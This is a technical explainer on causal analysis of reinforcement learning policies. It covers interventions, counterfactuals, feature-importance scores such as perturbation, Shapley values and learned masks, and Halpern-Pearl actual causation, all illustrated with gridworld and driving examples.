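# Causal analysis of reinforcement learning policies: explaining, simplifying and improving them

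## What it means to ask for the causes of an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule (usually a neural network) that picks an action based on what the agent currently observes. Such policies play Go and video games, control robots and allocate resources in computer networks. A high score shows that a policy works, but not which observations it relies on, which of its decisions earned the score, or what change of circumstances would make it fail.

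Causal analysis investigates these things by experiment. The analyst changes an input, an action or a part of the policy, runs the agent again and measures what follows. Stating exactly what such an experiment measures requires terms from both reinforcement learning and causal inference. The two fields developed almost without contact, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. A small example can illustrate both sets of terms.

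### A gridworld with lava

Gridworlds are little boards on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Take one with nine cells:

| Top-left | Top-middle | Top-right |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-left | Ledge | Middle-right |
| Start | Lava | Goal |

At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right. Every move subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 10, and falling into the lava subtracts 10. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into the lava. The ledge is slippery, and an agent that steps onto it slides into the lava one time in five. There are two sensible routes. The ledge route takes four moves (up, right, right, down). The top route takes six (up, up, right, right, down, down) and carries no risk.

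This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state usually consists of several state features; for now these are just the agent's row and column. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable and the policy has to choose actions based on what the agent sees.

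The return is the total reward of an episode, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R_t$. With γ set to 1, the top route always returns 10 − 6 = 4. The ledge route returns 10 − 4 = 6 if the agent doesn't slide and −10 − 2 = −12 if it does. Because the return can vary by chance, the theory uses expectations. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. From the start, the ledge route has an expected return of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−12) = 2.4, and the top route has an expected return of 4.

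The routes split at the middle-left cell. The Bellman equations, which relate the value of each step to the value of the next, give the action values there. Moving right gives a reward of −1, then leads to the lava with probability 0.2 and otherwise to the ledge. The rest of the trip from the ledge is worth 8, so Q = −1 + 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 8 = 3.4 for moving right. Moving up is worth 5.

### Interventions, confounders and counterfactuals

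A structural causal model, or SCM, is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write an MDP like this:

$$S_0 = f_I(U_I), \quad A_t = \pi(S_t), \quad S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), \quad R_t = f_R(S_t, A_t)$$

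Here π is the policy, and the U terms contain all the randomness, so fixing their values determines the whole episode. In the gridworld, U_t can be a random number between 0 and 1, and an agent stepping onto the ledge slides if U_t is below 0.2. (The gridworld's reward also depends on the cell where the agent lands, but this makes no essential difference.) *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) was an early use of this form, applying it to partially observable processes to reason about past episodes. Deng and colleagues note that translation into this form is always possible.

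An intervention sets or shifts a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer fully determine it. This replaces the variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. For example, do(A₁ = up) means forcing the agent's second move (steps count from zero) to be "up", whatever the policy would have chosen. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead add a small random shift to each action, so that the policy's choice still largely determines it. An intervention can also replace the entire decision rule, and in that sense deploying a policy is an intervention on the environment.

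The average causal effect is the difference an intervention makes to the expected value of an outcome. For the choice in the middle-left cell,

$$E[G \mid do(A_1 = \text{right})] - E[G \mid do(A_1 = \text{up})] = 2.4 - 4 = -1.6$$

The two action values differ by the same amount (3.4 − 5) because an action value already describes what happens if the agent *takes* the action. An agent that learns from its own current behaviour is running experiments, so it can learn the total effects of its actions directly.

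Someone who only reads the logs can misjudge which route is better. Suppose half of all episodes follow a frost, which leaves ice on the ledge. The agent slides two times in five on ice and never without it, so the overall risk is still one in five and the figures above still hold. Now suppose the policy has the presence of ice as a third feature and learns to take the top route when there is ice and the ledge when there is none. Its ledge episodes all return 6 and its top episodes all return 4. An analyst whose records omit the weather will find the ledge 2 points better, though forcing the agent along the ledge in every episode would return 1.6 points less on average than forcing it along the top route. Frost is a confounder, a variable that influences both a supposed cause (the route) and its supposed effect (the return) and so makes them correlated.

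Observational and interventional probabilities can differ greatly. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an inventory problem in which an unrecorded operating error affects a manager's orders, the next day's stock and the day's profit. In the manager's records, an empty stockroom with no new order is full the next day with probability 0.1. If an agent *decides* not to order, regardless of the error, the probability is 0.82. The manager's usual ordering earns an expected discounted profit of 1, while a simple policy computed from the interventional figures earns 8.2.

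A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular episode if something in it had been different and all else, including chance, had stayed the same. *Causality a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses the example of a lawn and a sprinkler to set out the three steps for working one out: using what happened to update the noise, making the intervention, and predicting the result. Suppose the agent stepped onto the ledge and slid, for a return of −12. The slide means that U₁ was below 0.2. If we replace the step with "up" and leave the noise as it is, the agent walks round for a return of 4, so the decision to step onto the ledge lowered the return by 16. In an episode where the agent kept its footing, the same decision raised it by 2. The average causal effect of −1.6 is the weighted average of these two effects (0.2 × −16 + 0.8 × 2), so it is not the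 effect in either kind of episode.

### Four questions about one policy

Kekić and colleagues describe an episode as a causal chain in which observations lead to actions, actions change the environment, and these changes produce new states and rewards. The question "why did the agent do that?" may be about any link in this chain.

Someone asking for the causes of an agent's behaviour may want to know which features determine an action. This question concerns only the policy, so in principle the analyst can answer it without the environment, by changing the network's inputs and observing its output. For the frost-wise policy in the middle-left cell, changing the ice feature changes the move.

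An analyst may instead ask which decisions determine the return. In the gridworld, the choice in the middle-left cell has by far the largest effect, while a wasted move in the top-right corner lowers the return by only a point or two. To measure these effects, the analyst has to run the environment and compare the policy's choice with an alternative, often a default action such as repeating the last move.

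Why one episode ended as it did is a counterfactual question. When the agent ends up in the lava, the ice, the step it took and bad luck all contributed. The formal definition of an actual cause picks out a minimal set of such facts on which the outcome depended.

Finally, the question can be about a pattern across episodes, as when Kekić and colleagues ask why a policy fails or succeeds. For the gridworld, the answer might be a single summary quantity, such as the number of steps onto an icy ledge, that accounts for most of the difference between good and bad returns.

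The causes of a policy's actions can differ from the causes of their outcomes. If a policy takes the ledge route in all weathers, ice has no influence on any of its actions. But ice is among the causes of each of its falls, and frost explains its bad episodes as a group. Whether an explanation is right to name ice as important therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer.

### Why policies suit experiments, and what stays hard

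A trained policy is easier to study causally than most things, because an analyst with a simulator can try different actions in the same situation and compare the results. A physician cannot do this with two treatments for the same patient on the same day. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), a technical report from DeepMind, treats agent and environment as one SCM whose noise is a random seed. The analyst can reset a run, rewind it, give it a new seed or branch it at a chosen moment. Rerunning with the old seed and one altered action yields the counterfactual without any inference about the noise, provided the simulator still uses its random numbers in the same places after the change. The analyst can also freeze the network's weights, so that the agent cannot adapt its policy to any intervention. Hammond and colleagues distinguish such interventions from those to which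 an agent can adapt its policy. Much of this is impossible outside the simulator. Nobody can rewind a robot's fall, and trying out alternative policies on patients would be dangerous and unethical.

Features are correlated even inside the simulator. Suppose the frost also turns the floor pale, and the policy takes both the ice and the floor's colour as inputs. The two features always agree, so ordinary episodes cannot show which one affects the policy's actions, however many we collect. Painting the floor pale on a mild day separates the two features. But training included no such days, so the policy's reaction may be a poor guide to how it works on normal ones.

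An action's effects can also be delayed. The benefit of moving up from the middle-left cell arrives five moves later, after other decisions. Working out which actions deserve credit for an outcome is the credit assignment problem, a long-standing difficulty in reinforcement learning. The intervening decisions also make the experiment ambiguous. Suppose the analyst changes the second move of a recorded ledge episode (up, right, right, down) to "up". If the policy chooses the remaining moves from the agent's new position, the agent reaches the goal by the top route. If the analyst replays the remaining recorded moves, the agent goes right along the top row, then down onto the ledge, and never reaches the goal. Both interventions are legitimate, but they measure different effects.

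Randomness is the most awkward of the difficulties. It makes estimates noisy, which more episodes can fix. Returns on the ledge route have a standard deviation of 7.2, so after 100 episodes the standard error of the average is still 0.72, almost half the size of the effect being measured. Randomness also makes counterfactuals ambiguous, and more episodes don't help with that. Suppose the agent could also jump to the ledge, with the same one-in-five risk of sliding as walking. It walked and slid. Would it have slid if it had jumped? If a gust of wind decides both outcomes, it certainly would have. If each way of moving has its own independent luck, it would have slid with probability 0.2. If one random number makes walkers slide when it is below 0.2 and jumpers slide when it is above 0.8, the agent would not have slid. All three SCMs give exactly the same transition probabilities, so we can't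 tell which is right from any record of walks and jumps, however long.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) likewise points out, for teams of agents, that the decision process alone does not determine what another action would have led to, whereas an SCM with its noise fixed yields a single trajectory. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) give a numerical example in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. In their three-state process, one state leads to two others with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. After the agent has made a certain different transition, the counterfactual versions of those probabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The Gumbel-max model, a popular way of fixing the noise, gives 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and co-authors object that an outcome that could have occurred but did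 not should not become more likely in the counterfactual. Both outcomes were possible in the observed step, so neither probability may rise, and because they must add up to 1, they stay at 0.4 and 0.6. This principle seems reasonable, but it is still an assumption. A simulator does not need it, because the code fixes how the noise enters. When a process is known only from data, the transition probabilities are also estimates, and the 2026 paper by the same three researchers computes bounds that allow for both sources of uncertainty.

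### What matters to the environment and what matters to the policy

The pale floor shows why we need to distinguish two senses of "important feature". A feature matters to the environment if changing it, with the action held fixed, changes the next state or the reward. It matters to the policy if changing it in the policy's input changes the action. The arrow from state to action in a causal diagram marks only a possible dependence, so it does not establish that a feature matters to the policy; a network may receive a feature without using it.

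Suppose two policies are trained in an environment where frost always brings both ice and a pale floor. One policy chooses its route based on the ice, and the other based on the floor's colour. They behave identically in training, and both have a value of 5. On a mild day with a pale floor, the colour policy takes the long way round and gets 4 when it could have got 6. On a frosty day with a dark floor, it walks onto the ice for an expected return of −1.2, when the top route would return 4. The floor's colour determines this policy's route even though it has no effect on footing, and the policy ignores the ice, which does.

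A 2021 DeepMind report described two trained agents that behaved alike for different reasons. Their maze had a floor of grass or sand and a reward pill on the left or right, with a hidden confounder linking the floor type to the pill's location. One agent followed the floor type, which had no bearing on the reward, and ignored the pill. The other followed the pill and ignored the floor. Observers could not tell the agents apart until the floor and pill location were set independently. Researchers have since experimented on policies trained for harder tasks. In 2025, Kekić and colleagues intervened on actions instead of features and uncovered biases and failure modes in policies for swinging up a pendulum and playing robot table tennis.

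Even specialists can easily confuse the two senses. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to find the state features that "truly matter for decisions" in two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. It trains a model of the environment alongside the policy, scores features by the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one, and checks the scores against physical knowledge of the task. This is a sound way to learn what moves the pole, but the derivative contains no term for the policy. At any given state, a controller that ignored the cart's position would therefore get the same scores as one that depended on it.

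## Measuring which inputs drive an action

A score for what drives an action has to take the policy into account, and even then there is more than one thing to measure. Take a policy simple enough to write out in full. It receives three features and outputs one number, say the force on a cart:

$$a = 2x_1 + x_2$$

The third feature, x₃, enters the network but has no influence on the output. The features also depend on one another:

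$$x_2 = 0.5x_1 + u, \qquad x_3 = x_1 + e$$

Here x₁, u and e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

### Correlation, direct effect and total effect

| Feature | Correlation with the action | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.93 | 2 | 2.5 |
| x₂ | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |

The direct effect of a feature is the change in the action when the analyst raises that feature by one unit in the policy's input and holds the other inputs fixed. The total effect is the change in the action when the feature rises by one unit in the world and the variables that depend on it change too. Raising x₁ by 1 also raises x₂ by 0.5, so the total effect of x₁ on the action is 2.5.

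The correlations do not match the causal effects. Substituting for x₂ gives a = 2.5x₁ + u, which has variance 7.25. The covariance of x₃ with the action is 2.5, so their correlation is 2.5/√(2 × 7.25), or about 0.66. This is close behind the correlation for x₂, although changing x₃ would not change the action. A regression of the action on x₃ alone has a slope of 1.25, larger than the real effect of x₂. Regressing on all three features together would recover the direct effects here, because the policy is linear and the features vary separately. It would fail for two features that always agree, like the ice and the pale floor.

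Direct and total effects are both causal, and which one we need depends on the question. We need the direct effect to predict how far off the action will be if a faulty sensor reads x₁ one unit too high (2), and the total effect to predict how much higher the action will be if x₁ really is one unit higher (2.5). Direct effects depend only on the network, while total effects also depend on how the features influence each other in the environment, so a feature can have a direct effect but no total effect. For example, if x₂ were −2x₁ + u, the total effect of x₁ would be zero, but the sensor fault would still shift the action by 2.

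The same problem arises in reverse, when we ask which features the agent's actions can influence. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) shows that selecting features by observed association can rank a confounded distractor above a feature the actions do affect, particularly when the effect is delayed or random. It proposes using the agent's own actions as interventions instead.

### Perturbing one feature and letting the others follow

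Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, aim to measure total effects for one decision at a time. Their method needs a trained policy with its action values, a record of the policy's episodes, and the skeleton of a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which others but leaves out the equations. The skeleton in this method has arrows between features at the same time step, from every feature to the action, and from one time step to the next.

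The analyst first learns a structural causal model with additive noise from the record:

$$V_i = f_i(\text{direct causes of } V_i) + U_i$$

Because the noise is simply added, the analyst can recover it for any recorded decision by subtracting the function's prediction from the observed value. The next step is to add a small amount δ to one feature, recompute everything downstream with the noise unchanged, and see what the action becomes. The importance of feature i is

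$$w_i = \frac{|A(s_i + \delta) - a|}{\delta}$$

where a is the original action and A(s_i + δ) the recomputed one. Wang and colleagues average the results for a positive and a negative δ, and the scores for all the features form the importance vector. For the three-feature policy the vector is [2.5, 1, 0].

Recovering the noise made no difference in that case because every relation is linear. It matters in a toy example from the paper, where the action contains the term s₁ − 2s₂² and the second feature is s₂ = 2s₁ + u₂. With s₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = −0.14, s₂ is 0.86. A small rise in s₁ then raises the action directly at a rate of 1 and lowers it through s₂ at a rate of 6.88, for a total of −5.88. Different noise would change s₂ and therefore the total. The indirect effect also reverses the sign of the total effect, which the absolute value in the formula hides.

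Discrete actions cause another difficulty because a small perturbation often leaves the chosen action unchanged, and the feature then scores zero, as an unused feature would. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a second score, which measures the change in the action's value Q instead of the change in the action. This score can also mislead, as their counterexample shows. The reward is 100s₂ + a·s₁, with the action a between −1 and 1. The best policy depends only on the sign of s₁, but the value score ranks s₂ far higher because s₂ dominates the reward. They recommend the action score by default and the value score as a supplement.

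To measure effects over time, the analyst chains copies of the one-step model, assuming the equations stay the same at every step. A perturbation to an earlier feature or action then passes through the copies to the current action.

### Four tasks from 2022

In the crop irrigation task, the policy sets the day's water from humidity, crop weight and solar radiation. Wang and colleagues compared their method's scores with those from a saliency map, which here perturbs one input and holds the rest fixed. Their method gave humidity a higher score because humidity also affects crop weight. By their published equations, the difference should be small. In the state they show, one unit of humidity changes irrigation by about −0.60 directly and by less than a tenth as much through crop weight. Their score for rainfall is more informative, because rainfall is not an input to the policy and so a saliency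 map cannot score it. One more unit of rain raises humidity by 0.7, which cuts irrigation by about 0.42.

In the collision avoidance task, a car must reach an endpoint as fast as possible and stop there. The state contains the car's velocity, its distance from the start and its distance to the end. The optimal policy accelerates fully until the distance to the end falls to a critical value, then brakes fully. This rule uses only the distance to the end, so a saliency map gives the distance from the start a score of zero. The causal method gave both distances the same peak score of 0.502 around the moment of braking, because its graph has an arrow from the distance from the start to the distance to the end.

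In Blackjack, the features are the player's hand, whether the player holds a usable ace, and the dealer's visible card. The action score for the hand was zero at most steps because one more point seldom changed the decision to draw or stick. Wang and colleagues found the value score more reasonable here, since the hand is central to the game. They also measured how perturbations at different steps affected the last action of a five-step game. The scores for the hand and the dealer's card hardly varied with the step perturbed, because a point added early is still there at the end. Among past actions, more recent ones scored higher.

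The lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight features and four engine commands, was the hardest task. Importance peaked three times in the landing the paper examines. Angle, angular speed and horizontal speed mattered most in free fall, vertical speed gained importance as the craft approached the ground, and horizontal position and speed had high scores at touchdown. The scores matched the saliency map except for the two position coordinates and the angle, which influence the action both directly and through the legs' contact with the ground.

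A saliency map is a more demanding baseline than random scores, the only baseline in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*. But Wang and colleagues judged the results mostly by whether they made sense for the task. They report no test in which they changed a feature in the simulator, let the other features respond, and compared the policy's new action with the predicted one. The scores also depend on the size of δ. In the collision task, a larger δ spread the importance over more time steps and lowered its peak, so scores from perturbations of different sizes are not comparable.

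A policy that outputs probabilities can avoid the zeros seen in Blackjack, because its probabilities can shift even when the most likely action stays the same. *Breaking Habits* (2025) measured these shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It found that agents relied more on causal factors when their training used advantages, which compare an action's value with the average value in that state.

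### What happens if the graph is wrong

These total effects depend on the skeleton, which Wang and colleagues take as given. They suggest drawing it from background knowledge or from causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from statistical patterns. They acknowledge that an imperfect model biases the scores.

The bias can be large. In the collision task, the distance travelled and the distance remaining always add up to the same number, so the equations work equally well with the arrow pointing from the distance remaining to the distance travelled. With the arrow reversed, the distance travelled no longer leads to the action, so its score drops from 0.502 to zero even though the policy hasn't changed. No record of the car's trips could show which direction is right.

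Wrong arrows can also distort the total effects for the three-feature policy. Leaving out the arrow from x₁ to x₂ lowers the total effect of x₁ from 2.5 to 2. An analyst might also reverse an arrow by assuming that x₃ causes x₁. If the data are normally distributed, a linear model with this reversed arrow fits the records exactly as well as the true one, but it gives x₃ a total effect of 1.25 even though the policy does not use x₃. In a simulator, the analyst can test the assumption by setting x₃ and checking whether x₁ changes. With recorded data alone, reporting direct effects alongside total effects is safer because direct effects do not depend on the arrows between features.

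### Dividing an action among the features

Perturbation measures how an action responds to small changes. Shapley values instead divide up the whole difference between what the policy does when it knows the state and what it would do knowing nothing. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Let v(C) be what a group C of players achieves. If the players join one at a time, each adds something to v, and a player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of joining:

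$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all players. For example, parties A and B might each have 49 seats in a 100-seat parliament, and party C might have 2. Any two parties can pass a vote but none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, players who never contribute get nothing, and the shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sums of the shares in the individual games. To apply the formula to a policy, the analyst treats the features as players. The conditions guarantee a consistent division of v, but the analyst still has to choose v.

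Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguished three quantities that one might divide among the inputs: the policy's choice of action, its value function's prediction, and its performance. They worked out the theory for all three in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). One of their examples is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and shows a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn loses the car 1 point, and arriving earns it 10. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip.

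If the car follows the arrows and turns at random without them, the arrow accounts entirely for the *action* at both junctions. It adds nothing to the *performance* at the first junction, where either turn returns 8, but it adds 5 points at the second, where turning left returns 9 and a random turn averages 4. An observer *predicting* the return can also use the distance, which the car ignores, because the 10-mile sign means 8 points to come and the 2-mile sign means 9.

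Earlier studies often applied SHAP, a software package for estimating Shapley values, to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 that this explains only the predicted return. In one of their gridworlds the best move is always north, so knowing the vertical coordinate changes neither the action nor the return. Dividing the value function among the inputs still gave this coordinate a share of −0.5 in one state, because it helps to predict the distance to the goal. In noughts and crosses, perfect play against a perfect opponent always ends in a draw, so every position has value 0 and every square gets a share of 0, even when the agent must immediately block a winning line. Dividing the agent's performance instead gave the largest shares to the opponent's two marks in that line.

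The analyst computes performance shares by giving the policy partial information in the state under study and full information in every other state. In the Taxi task, where the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, the destination had a negative share before the pickup, because knowing it without the passenger's location made the agent more likely to drive to the wrong place. On a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board with two mines, the square with by far the largest share held the only clue that located the second mine. An input's share of the action can also differ from its share of the performance. In another gridworld, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, but the two contributed equally to performance because the horizontal coordinate also raised the probability of the worst move.

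### How to hide a feature, and whether the result is causal

A network trained on three features has no setting for "unknown", so the analyst needs some way to simulate a feature's absence. The marginal method fills in the hidden features with values from randomly chosen states that the policy visits. The conditional method draws only from visited states that agree with the features still known. For the probability of an action a in state s, these are

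$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = E[\pi(s_C, S_{\bar C}, a)], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(C) = E[\pi(S, a) \mid S_C = s_C]$$

where $\bar C$ is the set of hidden features. If the action is a continuous number, the expected action takes the place of the probability. A third option is to set the known features by intervention in the causal graph and let the others follow.

The choice matters a lot for the three-feature policy. In the state x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, x₃ = 1, the action is 2.5. This example assumes that the variables are normally distributed. The average action is 0, so the shares must add up to 2.5.

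| Method of hiding features | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.60 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Intervention in the causal graph | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional method gives more credit to the unused x₃ than to x₂ because it measures how much knowing an input helps predict the action, and knowing x₃ helps predict x₁ and therefore the action. The marginal shares follow the direct effects. Interventions in the graph also give x₁ credit for part of its influence through x₂, but they require the graph.

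Beechey and colleagues nonetheless preferred the conditional method in 2025. The marginal method can combine feature values that never occur together, and they argue that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear interpretation. They add that trained networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a guarantee of zero for unused features is less useful than it seems. Both points have some merit, but conditional shares don't separate the features that drive an action from those that only help to predict it. Beechey and colleagues themselves warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms. Performance shares come closer to a causal quantity because they compare the returns of policies that act differently in one state, though the way those policies act still depends on the method of hiding features.

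Analysts often want one score per feature for the whole policy, and the obvious way to get it is to average each feature's scores over states. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) recorded the states that a trained policy visited, sampled some of them, and averaged the scores from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model to the policy's responses around one state. However, Beechey and colleagues proved that conditional shares of an action's probability always average to zero over the states the policy visits, because positive and negative shares cancel. Averaging absolute values avoids this but hides whether a feature made the action more or less likely.

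Averaging a feature's importance over the whole policy can also hide how much it matters for a particular action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes agents' policies with logical rules and scores features separately for each action. In a simulated warehouse, whether a shelf was a good one mattered much more for loading it than it did on average across the policy.

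The computation required limits all of these methods. The 16 squares of the small Minesweeper board already have 65,536 subsets, and for larger problems the analyst would also have to learn the conditional distributions. In 2025 Beechey and colleagues outlined a way to sample orders and states instead of going through them all, but they did not test how well it works. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) focuses on this computational problem.

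### Finding the features in an image

A single pixel is not a useful feature, and a causal graph of 7,000 pixels is impractical to draw. Wang and colleagues name images as a limitation of their method. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn its features during training instead. Their method suits tasks with several sources of reward. In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer earns a reward of 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling in its holes. Each source i has its own action-value function Qⁱ, and the agent takes the action with the highest total value across sources. Each source also has a mask, a learned filter that keeps some parts of the encoded image and suppresses the rest.

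Call the part that mask i keeps zⁱ. Training imposes three main conditions on it:

$$\text{sufficiency: } \min E\Bigl\|\sum_i R(z^i, a) - r\Bigr\| \qquad \text{sparsity: } \max \sum_i H(s \mid z^i) \qquad \text{orthogonality: } \min \sum_{i \ne j} I(z^i; z^j)$$

Sufficiency means that a model R can predict the reward r from the masked parts and the action. Sparsity means that each part contains as little information as possible about the full state s. H measures the remaining uncertainty, but in practice the training penalises large masks instead. Orthogonality means that the parts for different rewards share little information, as measured by I. Sufficiency alone would allow a mask that keeps the whole image.

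The training also tries to make the encoding insensitive to features known to be irrelevant, such as the score on the screen. It splits each image into the amplitude and phase of its spatial frequencies, blends the amplitude with that of an image without the score, and rewards the encoder for giving nearly the same output as for the original image. Blending amplitudes slightly alters the whole picture, so this intervention is less targeted than painting over the score.

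The two versions, Q-Mask and R-Mask, support different claims. In Q-Mask, the action-value functions receive only the masked parts of the image, so the mask limits what the policy can use. In R-Mask, the masks are used to predict rewards while the action-value functions receive the full image, so the policy may depend on something the mask doesn't show. Lu and colleagues checked this in their 2024 experiments by counting how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked image as from the full one. With R-Mask, the actions matched in 84.6 percent of cases in Gopher and 65.8 percent in MsPacman.

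In MsPacman, a version of R-Mask without the sparsity and orthogonality conditions reached 88.2 percent agreement, but its masks kept 93 percent of the state and looked much alike. High agreement is easy to reach when masks hide so little. Q-Mask's masks, by contrast, shrank to 0.03 percent of the state's size, and the agent scored 19.75, compared with 27.86 for R-Mask.

The masks looked sensible in Gopher, where one followed the gopher and the farmer and another followed the ground. A comparison model that predicted rewards without the conditions put weight on a passing bird. Lu and colleagues ran a stricter test on a small grid with a monster and a treasure, where the right masks are known. The treasure reward depends only on the coordinates of the agent and the treasure, and the monster penalty only on those of the agent and the monster. Over ten runs, Q-Mask deviated from the right masks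 by 0.51 on average and R-Mask by 1.91; a deviation below 1 counts as good. In the example they show, R-Mask predicted rewards fairly well although its treasure mask let through some information about the monster, so good predictions are weak evidence that a mask has found the right causes.

The method also needs separate rewards with separate causes. In MsPacman, the agent can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, and the masks for ghosts and pills were often similar. Because the masks form during training, the method cannot be applied to an existing policy.

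More recent work has intervened on features that a trained network already contains. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) searched language models trained with reinforcement learning for internal features behind their success on tasks outside their training. Setting these features to zero made one model fail on more than 40 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly in two question-answering benchmarks. These questions were chosen because the features seemed critical to them, so the figure overstates the effect on an ordinary question. Amplifying the same features in the model from before reinforcement learning improved its answers. Neither intervention shows which words in the input activate the features, because both act inside the network.

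## Finding the causes of one episode's outcome

Feature scores describe how a policy reaches its decisions. After an accident, people usually want to know what caused the outcome of that particular episode. Suppose a policy is driving a car towards a stationary truck. The car speeds up, brakes late and hits the truck. Whether a different decision would have prevented the crash depends on the road.

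| Speed | Braking | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Late | Crash | Crash |
| Slow | Late | No crash | Crash |
| Fast | Prompt | No crash | Crash |
| Slow | Prompt | No crash | No crash |

On the dry road, changing either decision alone would have prevented the crash. Each decision therefore passes the but-for test that lawyers use, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. On the wet road, each mistake is enough to cause a crash by itself, so the crash would still have happened if only one had been changed. Neither mistake passes the test, even though the policy's driving clearly contributed to the crash. Outcomes with more than one sufficient cause are called overdetermined.

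### The definition of an actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that copes with such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave a simpler version. It applies to a structural causal model M whose noise u has the values it had in the episode. Let X be a set of variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

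- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables W (possibly empty), such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, AC2 requires

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

On the wet road, let X contain both decisions. Both decisions and the crash happened. Changing both decisions, with W empty, prevents the crash, but changing only one does not. The two decisions together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. On the dry road, each decision is a cause by itself.

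Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each decision is a cause on either road, because the analyst can give the variables in W values they did not actually have. If we suppose the car braked promptly on the wet road, whether it crashes depends only on its speed. An extra condition limits this freedom, but some odd results remain. In one of Halpern's examples, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. If there is also a third candidate with no votes, the two votes for the runner-up are causes of the winner's victory under the older versions. Under the 2015 version, any eight of the winner's voters form a cause, because the result would change if they all switched to the runner-up. This seems more sensible, but there are 24,310 such groups of eight, and each is a separate cause.

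We need the set W when one cause pre-empts another. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, whatever we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

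Freezing variables in this way makes the causes we find depend on which variables the model contains. Suppose the wet-road model has a variable for "low-speed crash", which occurs when the car is slow and brakes late. No such crash occurred in the episode, so we can freeze this variable at "no". Slowing down then prevents the crash, so speeding up is the sole cause and late braking is not part of any cause. Halpern considers this dependence desirable, since including such a variable suggests that we care how the outcome came about. This defence is fair, but two analysts can still apply the definition correctly to the same episode and disagree.

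The causes also depend on how the policy reacts to a change. The example so far treats the two decisions as unrelated. If the policy would have braked promptly at low speed, slowing the car prevents the crash without changing anything else. Speeding up is then a cause by itself, and AC3 rules out the pair as a cause.

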